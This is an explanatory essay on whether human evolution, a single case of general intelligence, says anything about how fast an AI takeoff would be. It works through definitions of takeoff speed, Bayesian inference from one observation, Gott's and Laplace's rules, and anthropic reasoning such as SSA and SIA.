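# What a single evolved case of general intelligence can tell us about AI takeoff speed

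## What has been observed, and what is it supposed to tell us?

An AI takeoff is AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Nobody has seen one, so people who forecast how sudden it would be look for precedents. The precedent they argue about most is human evolution. Brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years before a single species of ape developed farming, science and industry and transformed the planet, all in very little time by evolutionary standards. Some forecasters conclude that greater intelligence brings modest benefits up to some point and enormous benefits beyond it, and that AI will follow the same course.

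Takeoff speed matters to forecasters because it determines how much warning anyone would get. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count it among the three questions that most divide the field. They expect yearly assessments to come too late if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. In the best-known dispute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over Hanson's gradualist side, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

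### The observation

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and one lineage has developed science and technology. Its closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, a comparison of the DNA of living apes, dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The differences between the two therefore arose in roughly the last 0.13 per cent of the planet's history.

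Human intelligence is one success in an unknown number of attempts. Nobody knows how many planets have life, or how many of them have had it for billions of years without producing anything that could build a telescope.

The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was not a chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee line has been evolving for just as long as ours. Comparing the two living species shows how much they differ now, but not whether the human line changed at a steady rate or mostly in one late burst.

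The record also consists of achievements, from which people infer what the minds behind them were like. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, raises the possibility that humans owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to cleverer groups, whose members use language to share what they find out. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) If that is right, the claim that intelligence rose suddenly is already an interpretation of the record.

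### Three inferences from one case

People draw three different conclusions from this history, often in the same breath.

One concerns difficulty: whether general intelligence is easy or hard to find. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should manage it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set the argument out in steps:

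1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom use "non-hard" to describe a world in which small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. They contrast this with a world where workable designs are so rare that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces one. They accept the first step and are willing to grant the last, but they scrutinize the second and third. They scrutinize the second because the inhabitants of either world would look back and find that evolution had produced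 human-level intelligence.

None of the four steps is about speed, so someone could accept all of them and still expect machine intelligence to arrive either over thirty years of small improvements or in an afternoon.

A separate conclusion is that the change was abrupt. In the version of the argument that AI Impacts examines, humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than other hominids (the family of humans and great apes), yet only a short stretch of evolutionary time separates them. Either intelligence or the returns to it must therefore have jumped as evolution approached the human level. This argument doesn't depend on how likely the jump was, so it would be equally strong whether every planet with life made the same jump or only ours did.

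A further claim is that AI will repeat the human pattern. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects it. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's capabilities.) He points out that what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and that the next generation inherits only a slight change in the balance of traits. He thinks the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution, and that evolution is a bad model for AI training.

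Such a difference between evolution and AI development need not favour a slow takeoff, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses another, which is that evolution never optimised human brains for science, whereas developers could train AI systems intensely for it. If both differences hold, the human case might overstate or understate the speed of AI progress.

### How the three come apart

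An improbable step can have a very small effect. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10<sup>68</sup>, but getting that order has no consequences. Rare mutations often have little effect too. A change in one beetle's DNA may never have occurred before and may only darken its shell a little.

A probable step can have a very large effect. For example, the water behind an earth dam may rise a few centimetres a day for months during a long wet season while the valley below stays dry. Once the water passes the crest, it starts to cut into the dam, and the valley floods within hours. Given enough rain, the flood is close to certain from the start.

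An improbable event can also have slow consequences. A seed might reach a remote island once in a million years, and its descendants might then take a hundred thousand generations to fill the island with new species. So if we learned that the origin of human intelligence was a fluke, we could not infer that its consequences were sudden, or vice versa.

Evidence about how an ability evolved doesn't necessarily carry over to machines. Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects all mastered before people did. Because flight evolved several times, it is very unlikely to have been a freak event. But we can infer very little from this about how quickly aircraft would improve after 1903, because engineers worked with fixed wings, propellers and petrol engines, and improved their machines by methods that natural selection doesn't have.

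A step may also look abrupt only because the count began at zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to one, which was more progress than in all of previous history but had little effect on anyone's life. AI Impacts leaves such cases out when it counts discontinuities.

The essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues against the common view that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. It describes the gap in understanding and technology between the two species as a step from zero to one, which by its nature cannot happen again. On that view, the human jump was real and enormously important, but it is no guide to what comes after it. The strength of this argument depends on whether chimpanzees really score zero. AI Impacts suspect that whenever a new thing matters a great deal,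 there is some broader measure on which progress had already been made. For technology, one such measure might be "ability to get food out of a landscape", on which chimpanzees score well above zero.

### What "takeoff speed" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Clock time is a natural measure of how long governments would have to react, but it is awkward for comparisons with evolution. Six million years is short relative to the history of the Earth, although it spans some 240,000 human generations.

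A more widely applicable definition compares a change with the progress that came before it. AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it raises some measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from past progress, and expresses the size of the jump in years of progress at the old rate. Computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology; the group had verified about five such cases. Similarly, a sharp takeoff is a rise in AI capability far above the level extrapolated from earlier progress.

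The weak spot is the word "extrapolating", which AI Impacts admit involves judgement. If a quantity has doubled every year for a decade, a straight line drawn through the last two points will make next year look like a leap, while an exponential curve will make it look like more of the same. Feedback makes this harder. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that take over AI research and build better successors, which then do the research faster still, until years of advances fit into months or less. Each round of such a loop might be only a little quicker than the last, so that strictly speaking there is no jump anywhere. Set against the fairly steady progress of recent years, the result would still be a sharp takeoff. (Their case rests on this feedback, so it could hold even if the evolutionary argument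 failed completely.)

Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses world output rather than a measure of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. For example, takeoff is slow if output rises from 100 to 200 over four years and then to 400 in the fifth. It is fast if output grows by 3 per cent a year until the year in which it doubles. "Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

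The test also applies to other time spans. For example, an eight-year doubling should precede a two-year doubling. Kokotajlo used the test to check whether a fast takeoff would have any precedent in estimates of past world output, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are sparse.

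Christiano's test and the extrapolation test can give opposite answers. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may improve smoothly while it is still too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose the AI sector produces 0.05 units in a world that otherwise produces 100, and grows tenfold every year while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output in successive years is then about 100, 104, 111, 159 and 613. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, because output nearly quadruples in the last year and had not doubled over any earlier four-year period. The extrapolation test would not count it as fast, because anyone extending the AI sector's own trend could have predicted the jump.

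The opposite mismatch is also possible. A laboratory might make a large jump in capability that takes a decade to reach factories and offices, for example because of regulation or because firms are slow to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat how fast AI gains capability and how fast it transforms the economy as separate questions. The human precedent is ambiguous in the same way, since Christiano's test measures output and the argument from evolution is usually about minds.

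### How far one observation should move a belief

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, and a small example is enough to show the parts of it needed for the human case.

A bag holds nine ordinary dice and one trick die with a six on every face. Someone draws a die without looking, rolls it once, and gets a six. How likely is it that this is the trick die?

Before the roll the probability was 1 in 10. This is the **prior**, the probability a hypothesis has before one takes the observation into account. The **likelihood** is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true: a six is certain with the trick die and has a probability of 1/6 with an ordinary one. The theorem combines them to give the **posterior**, the probability of the hypothesis afterwards:

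P(trick | six) = P(six | trick) × P(trick) / P(six)

The denominator is the overall chance of a six, counting both kinds of die, which is (1 × 0.1) + (1/6 × 0.9) = 0.25. The posterior is therefore 0.1 / 0.25, or 40 per cent.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds on the trick die were 1 to 9. The **Bayes factor** is the ratio of the two likelihoods, 1 divided by 1/6, which is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 9, which is 40 per cent again. The factor measures how much the roll changes the odds, whatever they were before. If the bag had held five trick dice and five ordinary ones, rolling a six would have raised the probability from 50 to about 86 per cent. With one trick die in a thousand, the probability would have reached only 0.6 per cent.

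Now suppose that the person with the die rolls it out of sight until a six appears, and only then says "six". You would hear "six" with either die, so both likelihoods are 1, the Bayes factor is 1, and the odds don't change. The same reasoning underlies the objection that only a planet with intelligent life has anyone on it to notice that fact.

To assess the claim about difficulty, the forecaster has to compare how probable our history would be if intelligence were easy to evolve with how probable it would be if intelligence were hard to evolve. For the claim about abruptness, the comparison is between how probable so wide a gap between humans and chimpanzees would be if ability rises smoothly and how probable it would be if ability rises in a jump. The human record is harder to use as evidence for the claim about AI, because no machine took part in human evolution. Unless one already assumes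 some link between how evolution went and how AI development will go, the record is equally probable whether or not AI takes off sharply, so the Bayes factor is 1.

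## How much can a single observation say about a rate?

Earth can be treated as one trial of whether general intelligence evolves on a planet with life. Here it did. What does that result suggest about whether it would evolve on another such planet, and how long it would take?

The calculations below assume that we would have been as likely to notice a failed trial as a successful one. This is false in the human case, but assuming it makes the statistics easier to follow, and even then a single observation supports only limited conclusions about a rate.

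### One success in one trial

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate an unknown chance of success, p, while asking how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He pictured an urn holding black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and took every proportion to be equally likely before the first draw (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). Zabell (1989) derives Laplace's **rule of succession** from this uniform prior: after r successes in m trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (r + 1)/(m + 2). After one success in one trial, this is 2/3.

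That figure is very uncertain. The likelihood of one success is p, so a uniform prior gives a posterior density of 2p. The central 95 per cent interval runs from 0.16 to 0.99, so the trial might succeed nearly always or only about one time in six.

Other priors give other estimates. Laplace's prior belongs to a family with density proportional to p<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − p)<sup>α−1</sup>, for which the estimate after one success is (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). Laplace's uniform prior (α = 1) gives 2/3, Jeffreys' prior (α = 1/2) gives 3/4, and Haldane's prior, the limit as α shrinks to zero, gives 1. The *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that each of the three is flat on some scale. Laplace's is flat in p, Jeffreys' in the arcsine of 2p − 1, and Haldane's in the logarithm of the odds. Even someone who wants a prior that assumes nothing must therefore choose the scale on which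 it is flat, and specialists disagree about the choice.

Haldane's prior puts so much weight near 0 and 1 that, after a single success, the total posterior probability is infinite and cannot be rescaled to 1. His answer of 1 is therefore a limit, not the average of a proper posterior distribution.

All three priors also give zero probability to a universal law, the hypothesis that p is exactly 1, because they spread probability over the range from 0 to 1 without assigning any to a single value. No number of successes can then raise the law's probability above zero. The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that the resulting low confidence in generalisations matched nobody's actual beliefs. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) credits the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with proposing the first concrete remedy in 1932. He gave the universal law a prior probability of one half and spread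 the other half evenly over p, which multiplies Laplace's probability of another success by (n + 3)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. This rule is different from the prior that bears his name. With n = 1, it gives a probability of 8/9 for another success.

The gap between 2/3 and 8/9 grows quickly when the forecast covers more than one planet. From the same single success, Laplace's prior gives a 1/6 chance, or 17 per cent, that the next ten planets all succeed, while Haldane's rule gives 72 per cent.

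The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If thirty animal lineages on Earth each had a chance to evolve general intelligence and only one did, Laplace's rule gives the next lineage a 2/32 chance, or about 6 per cent.

### One waiting time

We know that intelligence evolved and roughly how long it took, and a waiting time is evidence about a rate.

The simplest model is a process with a constant rate λ, such as the decay of a radioactive atom: the chance that the event happens in the next moment is the same however long one has already waited. The average wait is then 1/λ, and the probability density of a wait of length t is λe<sup>−λt</sup>. (A path that needs several steps in sequence would not behave like this, so the model is a starting point.)

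A log-uniform prior gives every order of magnitude of λ the same probability, so its density is proportional to 1/λ. Multiplying it by the likelihood cancels the likelihood's factor of λ and leaves a posterior density of te<sup>−λt</sup>. The central 95 per cent of the posterior runs from 0.025/t to 3.69/t, so the upper end is about 146 times the lower end.

With a prior uniform in λ, the factor of λ in the likelihood remains, so the posterior density is t²λe<sup>−λt</sup>. The interval narrows to between 0.24/t and 5.57/t, and its ends differ by a factor of about 23. The extra precision comes from the prior, which assigns the same probability to a rate between 9 and 10 as to one between 0 and 1, and so favours high rates before there is any evidence.

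A forecaster could equally well claim ignorance about the average wait and use a prior that is uniform in that. This prior leans the other way, towards very long waits, and one observation can't overcome it. The posterior falls off so slowly at long average waits that its total is infinite. To get an answer, the forecaster has to set a maximum, and the answer depends heavily on which maximum they choose. If the average wait can be at most a thousand times t, the posterior median is about 41 times t. With a maximum of a million times t, it is about 1,330 times t.

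Suppose, purely for illustration, that t is the whole 4.5 billion years of the Earth's history:

| Prior | 95% interval for the average wait | With t = 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.27t to 39.5t | 1.2 to 178 billion years |
| Uniform in the rate | 0.18t to 4.1t | 0.8 to 18.6 billion years |
| Uniform in the average wait | none without a cutoff | none without a cutoff |

The log-uniform prior has two advantages here. It stays log-uniform whether one describes the process by its rate or by its average wait, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. Its interval is also valid for someone who rejects priors. If many people each observed one wait, t, from a constant-rate process and computed the range from 0.025/t to 3.69/t, 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true rate, whatever that rate was. The same choice of prior arises in studies of the origin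 of life, where it matters more.

### Forecasting a second case

Now take a second planet with the same rate as the first. If the rate were known, the probability of waiting longer than x there would be e<sup>−λx</sup>. Since it isn't, we average over the posterior from the log-uniform prior:

P(second wait > x) = ∫ e<sup>−λx</sup> × te<sup>−λt</sup> dλ = t/(t + x)

The probability that the second wait exceeds x is one half at x = t, so the second wait is as likely to be longer than the first as shorter. The probability is 97.5 per cent at x = t/39 and 2.5 per cent at x = 39t, so the 95 per cent interval runs from t/39 to 39t, a factor of 1,521.

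This is wider than the interval for the rate because the observed wait and the next wait both vary by chance. Even if we knew λ exactly, waits would still spread over a factor of 146.

For t = 4.5 billion years, the second planet's wait lies between 115 million and 175 billion years. A star like the sun lasts about 10 billion years, so a wait near the long end of that range would never finish. The formula gives a 31 per cent chance that the wait would outlast the star. Under the prior uniform in the rate, the chance is about 10 per cent.

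The average of the forecast is infinite because t/(t + x) falls so slowly as x grows. This long tail depends on allowing rates arbitrarily close to zero. Ord points out, for the related problem of how long something will survive, that if the rate is certain to exceed some floor, however low, the tail eventually falls exponentially. So a forecaster who has reason to think intelligence can't be rarer than some limit should include that limit in the forecast.

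The calculation also takes the shared rate for granted, so it doesn't extend to human engineers.

### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same two numbers by another route in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), where he estimated how much longer something already under way will last. If there is nothing special about the moment when you observe it, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of its life. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of its life has passed and 39/40 remain, and at the end the proportions are reversed. Its future should therefore last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott applies this to *Homo sapiens*, which he takes to be 200,000 years old, and gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

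Gott's formula matches the one used in the forecast above, but it applies to a different problem. Gott's interval estimates how much longer something that hasn't ended will last, and it relies on the observer arriving at a random time. The forecast estimates a new wait on a second planet, and it relies on the two planets having the same rate. So even if Gott's rule succeeded, that would not be evidence about the second planet.

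The rule has been quite successful. Gott applied it to the 44 plays and musicals running in and around Broadway on the day his paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted limits. Of the 313 world leaders in power that day, about 94 per cent left office within their predicted limits.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that such tests are irrelevant. Half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but we learn nothing from this about any one of them. Once we know how old a particular thing is, our prediction should depend on what we know about how long such things last. He mocks the rule with the example of a month-old baby at a baseball game, who by the rule would have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the next day's game.

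Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves picked out the six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined. All six had died by mid-2008, and Caves would have won every bet. Gott answers that the formula works for a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected his 95 per cent interval to hold for at least 22 of the 24.

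The disagreement over the dogs comes from a disagreement about priors. Gott's Bayesian derivation puts a log-uniform prior on the total duration T, then multiplies by 1/T, the likelihood of arriving at any given moment in a life of that length. Caves objects that long-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when someone looks, which adds a factor of T and cancels the 1/T. On his analysis, learning a thing's age only rules out total durations shorter than that age, and Gott's rule follows only if the prior for things in general is proportional to 1/T². Gott replies that if the typical duration is itself unknown over all orders of magnitude, the things we find in progress still follow a log-uniform distribution. Both derivations are mathematically sound, but Gott and Caves disagree about whether the prior that expresses our ignorance should describe everything that exists at some time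 or only the things we come across.

Ord concludes that the rule is calibrated without being accurate.

Suppose that on every person's birthday, we estimated that they would live for as many more years as they had already lived. Half the estimates would be too high and half too low, but most would be badly wrong, because we would give a five-year-old only five more years and an eighty-year-old another eighty.

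Caves's objection about things in progress doesn't apply to the forecast for a second planet, because the first wait is already complete. But his advice to use known time scales still holds, so a forecaster who knows something about how fast brains can evolve, or how long planets stay habitable, should include it in the prior instead of relying on t/39 and 39t.

### What one case can refute

A single case can be strong evidence against a hypothesis that made it very improbable, but it does little to distinguish between hypotheses that made it fairly likely. The evolution of general intelligence refutes the claim that evolution can't produce it. It also favors a hypothesis that gave the event a 50 per cent chance over one that gave it a chance of one in a million, by a Bayes factor of 500,000. Between hypotheses that gave it chances of 90 per cent and 50 per cent, the factor is only 1.8.

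A waiting time is much stronger evidence against high rates than against low ones. The rate that best fits a wait of t is 1/t. A rate a hundred times higher makes the observed wait about 10<sup>41</sup> times less probable, because the event would almost certainly have happened long before, while a rate a hundred times lower makes it only 37 times less probable. With t at 4.5 billion years, the observation all but excludes an average wait of 45 million years, but an average of 450 billion years remains plausible if there was already good reason to expect it.

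Even the evidence against low rates depends on the assumption that we would have noticed a failure.

### Why one case can't show how much cases vary

The constant-rate model assumes a particular amount of variation in waiting times between planets, and the intervals above depend on that assumption. Suppose instead that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve whose centre and width are both unknown, with a flat prior on the centre. Averaged over all possible centres, the probability density of the observed wait is the same for every width. The Bayes factor between any two widths is therefore exactly 1, so the observation doesn't change the forecaster's beliefs about how much waiting times vary.

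The forecast for a second planet depends heavily on that width. If waits typically differ from the central value by about 10 per cent, the second wait should fall within about 30 per cent of the first. If they typically differ by a factor of ten, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1/590 of the first wait to about 590 times it. We can't tell from the first wait which forecast to use. Likewise, we can't tell from the steepness of the human rise whether rises elsewhere would be equally steep.

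Statisticians have found an exception to the rule that one observation reveals nothing about spread. Suppose a biologist guesses that beetles of a new species average 10 millimetres, then catches one that measures 12. If lengths follow a bell curve, *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* (Rodríguez) gives a 90 per cent confidence interval for the average of the measurement plus or minus five times its distance from the guess, or 2 to 22 millimetres. The interval misses the true average only when the beetle's length is more than five times as far from the true average as from the guess. This is uncommon whatever the spread, because few beetles are that far from the average if lengths vary little, and few are that close to the guess if lengths vary a lot.

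The same method gives an upper bound of 16 millimetres on the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, with 90 per cent confidence. It rejects much larger spreads because they would have made a beetle so close to the guess improbable. It cannot reject a tiny spread, because a species of nearly identical 12-millimetre beetles would have produced the observation just as easily. Rodríguez shows that a lower bound above zero requires knowing in advance how far off the guess could be, relative to the spread.

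*Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters* (Gerard, 2026) traces these intervals back to 1962 and derives them from Bayesian principles. In Gerard's analysis, if the prior favours no particular scale, the observation does not change beliefs about the distance between the guess and the true average, measured in units of the spread.

Biologists and philosophers call this the "N = 1 problem". All known life on Earth descends from one common ancestor, so it counts as a single example. Cleland (2019) warns in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life* that nobody can safely generalise from it to life everywhere. Mariscal (2015) is more hopeful in *Universal biology*. A cell's volume grows faster than its surface, which limits the size of an unassisted cell on any planet. All life must also cope with radiation, copy its hereditary material faithfully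 and regulate its energy. If these problems have few solutions, Mariscal expects the same ones to recur.

His generalisations rest on geometry, mechanics and chemistry, which scientists have tested in many other cases. A comparable argument about intelligence would need a reason why brains anywhere must become more capable at a certain rate, or in a sudden jump. The argument would then depend mainly on that reason, and the human case would be one check on it.

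## Does our own existence show that intelligence evolves easily?

People who argue from evolution to AI usually treat Earth as a trial whose failure we could have observed. The main objection is that if intelligence had not evolved here, nobody would have existed to observe the failure.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reasoned that we shouldn't expect to find in nature a device too difficult for our technology to build, so anything we do find there can't be impossibly difficult to design. He estimated that evolution had turned inanimate matter into a technological civilisation in only two billion years. He thought machines might match people by the next decade.

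Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expects engineers to match evolution's success within centuries because, unlike evolution, they have foresight and so should be much faster. He admits that someone could resist this argument by claiming that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, but he thinks the argument still makes a reasonable initial case.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, describes evolution's success as an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never did, so a problem may well be easier for us than it was for evolution. But an upper bound is only useful if it is low, so it matters how much luck was involved. If it took evolution on an astronomical number of planets to produce intelligence once, the bound is too high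 to reassure an engineer.

The same problem affects a more literal version of the argument, in which engineers copy evolution by breeding programs on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. When they wrote in 2012, the fastest supercomputer performed 10<sup>16</sup>. They expect shortcuts to reduce the requirement by perhaps 5 orders of magnitude, or perhaps 25. But the estimate covers only one planet. If one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces intelligence, the engineers would have to repeat the simulation about 10<sup>1000</sup> times.

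### Why the odds may not move

In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg says that an **observation selection effect** exists when some property of a thing is correlated with an observer being there to see it. His examples include the bombers that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the Second World War. Engineers had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back, and Wald advised them to put armour where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back.

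Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea to intelligence. Let N be the hypothesis that most living planets produce intelligence, and H the hypothesis that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. For any evidence E, Bayes' theorem in odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | N)] × [P(H) / P(N)]

Suppose first that someone visits a randomly chosen living planet and finds intelligence there. If "most" means 90 per cent, then P(E | N) is 0.9 and P(E | H) is 10<sup>−1000</sup>. The Bayes factor for H over N is about 10<sup>−1000</sup>, so nobody could go on believing H.

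But we didn't pick the Earth at random. We observe it because we evolved here. If E is that observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, then P(E | H) = P(E | N) = 1, because all evolved observers find this whichever hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change, as with the die that someone rolled out of sight until it showed a six.

This holds only if H makes it likely that there are observers somewhere, a condition Neal (2006) includes when he states this kind of reasoning in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. If the universe had only 10<sup>22</sup> living planets, the chance under H that even one of them produced intelligence would be about 10<sup>−978</sup>, and the existence of any observers would be overwhelming evidence against H. So the most extreme version of the objection needs a universe with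 something like 10<sup>1000</sup> living planets, or an infinite one. A milder version, in which one living planet in 10<sup>15</sup> produces intelligence, needs far fewer.

The objection also doesn't apply to everything that evolved. Shulman imagines an engineer who notices that the Earth has both sonar and intelligence, and concludes that the two must be about equally hard to build. The engineer's inference about sonar is sensible, because we would not expect to find sonar here if it were very hard to evolve. But intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved, however hard that was. In Shulman and Bostrom's numerical example, we start out thinking it equally likely that 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers like us have echolocating animals. Finding such animals on Earth then makes the 100 per cent hypothesis 100 times as likely as the other.

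We can't apply such a test to anything that intelligence requires, because we would find it in our past however unlikely it was. The origin of life, complex cells and nervous systems could each have been extremely unlikely.

Selection can also distort the record when it hides only some occurrences of an event. Sandberg models a disaster that strikes some planets and makes some of those uninhabitable. Suppose it strikes 50 out of 100 planets and makes 45 of those uninhabitable. Of the 55 planets still habitable, only 5 were hit. If their inhabitants compared fossil records, they would estimate the risk of the disaster at 9 per cent, when it was 50 per cent.

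### Two rules, and a coin toss

The claim that the likelihood is 1 under both hypotheses assumes we should take our existence for granted and ask only what observers would see. Philosophers disagree about whether we should, and the two leading rules give different answers.

The **Self-Sampling Assumption** (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in some class, called the **observer class**. The **Self-Indication Assumption** (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. People who accept SIA usually combine it with SSA, and "SIA" below means the combination.

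Shulman and Bostrom use an example they call God's Coin Toss to compare the rules. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you wake up in one of the rooms.

Under SSA, with everyone God creates as the observer class, waking up gives you no evidence about the coin, because everyone wakes up in a room whichever way it lands, so the odds stay even. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten, which had a probability of 1 if the coin landed heads and 10/1,000 if it landed tails. The odds become 100 to 1 in favor of heads, a probability of 100/101.

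Under SIA, waking up is already evidence for tails. A thousand people wake up after tails and only ten after heads, so the odds are 100 to 1 on tails before you know your room number. Learning the number multiplies the odds on heads by 100, as before, which brings them back to even.

| | Heads : tails on waking | Bayes factor from the room number | Heads : tails afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 : 1 | 100 | 100 : 1 |
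| SIA | 1 : 100 | 100 | 1 : 1 |

Knowing that intelligence evolved on our planet is like waking up in a room, and finding out something further, such as whether the planet has echolocating animals, is like learning the room number. SSA and SIA agree about how much the further discovery should change the odds, but disagree about whether waking up should have changed them.

Shulman illustrates the case for SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then rings one random number from the directory if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Someone who rejects SIA can answer that people whose phones don't ring still exist, unlike people who are never born.

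Sleeping Beauty is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since she exists either way. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. They wake her on Monday and, only if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. If they repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Neal concludes that when Beauty wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, as SIA does, and he thinks the arguments for this answer are conclusive. Other philosophers, including David Lewis, say 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake up. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in his critique of SIA, *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds several of the arguments for the rule flawed or inconclusive.

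### What SIA implies about intelligence

A universe of a given size would have roughly 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us if N were true than if H were. So someone who accepts SIA and starts with even odds should consider N about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as H. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary evidence could hardly change this conclusion. If biologists found evidence that favoured H by a factor of a trillion trillion, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that H is false.

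SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we know that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth. If intelligence usually appeared much sooner, more planets would have it, but fewer would have got it as late as Earth did.

In the constant-rate model, the number of planets on which intelligence arrives at age t is proportional to λe<sup>−λt</sup>. This is greatest when the average wait equals t, so SIA favours an intermediate difficulty. The earlier calculation from a single waiting time used the same expression as its likelihood, so someone who accepts SIA can use that calculation unchanged, even though it assumed that we would have noticed if intelligence had not evolved.

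We also see no aliens. This could be evidence that intelligence is rare, because if civilisations were common and tended to spread, one might have settled the Earth before humans evolved. But SIA favours the explanation that intelligence is common and something stops civilisations from spreading. Travel between stars may be impossible, or civilisations may destroy themselves first. Shulman and Bostrom say that even if someone initially gave explanations of this kind only a 0.1 per cent chance, SIA would make them more probable than the hypothesis that advanced life is extremely rare.

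They also argue that if computers can simulate conscious people, advanced civilisations might create far more observers with our experiences than evolution did, and SIA would then favour the hypothesis that we are simulated. In that case, intelligence would need to evolve only often enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing. It could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system without much reducing the number of observers like us.

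More recent work has applied SIA to astronomy. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses it to predict how likely we are to see civilisations in other galaxies. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) weights each hypothesis about such civilisations by the total number of observers it implies, but describes finding a good model for that total as probably hopeless. It then takes into account that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang in a region that no expanding civilisation has filled.

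Many people find SIA's conclusions too strong for the evidence behind them. In a standard example, we can't tell from ordinary evidence whether the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species or only ten. A "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA concludes that ten trillion is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then seems to rule out the larger number, the philosopher still favors it, replying that the chance of fraud or error is far greater than one in a trillion.

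Infinite universes make the problem worse. If you give any nonzero probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like you, SIA requires you to become certain that they exist. Shulman calls the case for easy intelligence under SIA "almost an a priori argument", because the number of observers overwhelms nearly any prior or data.

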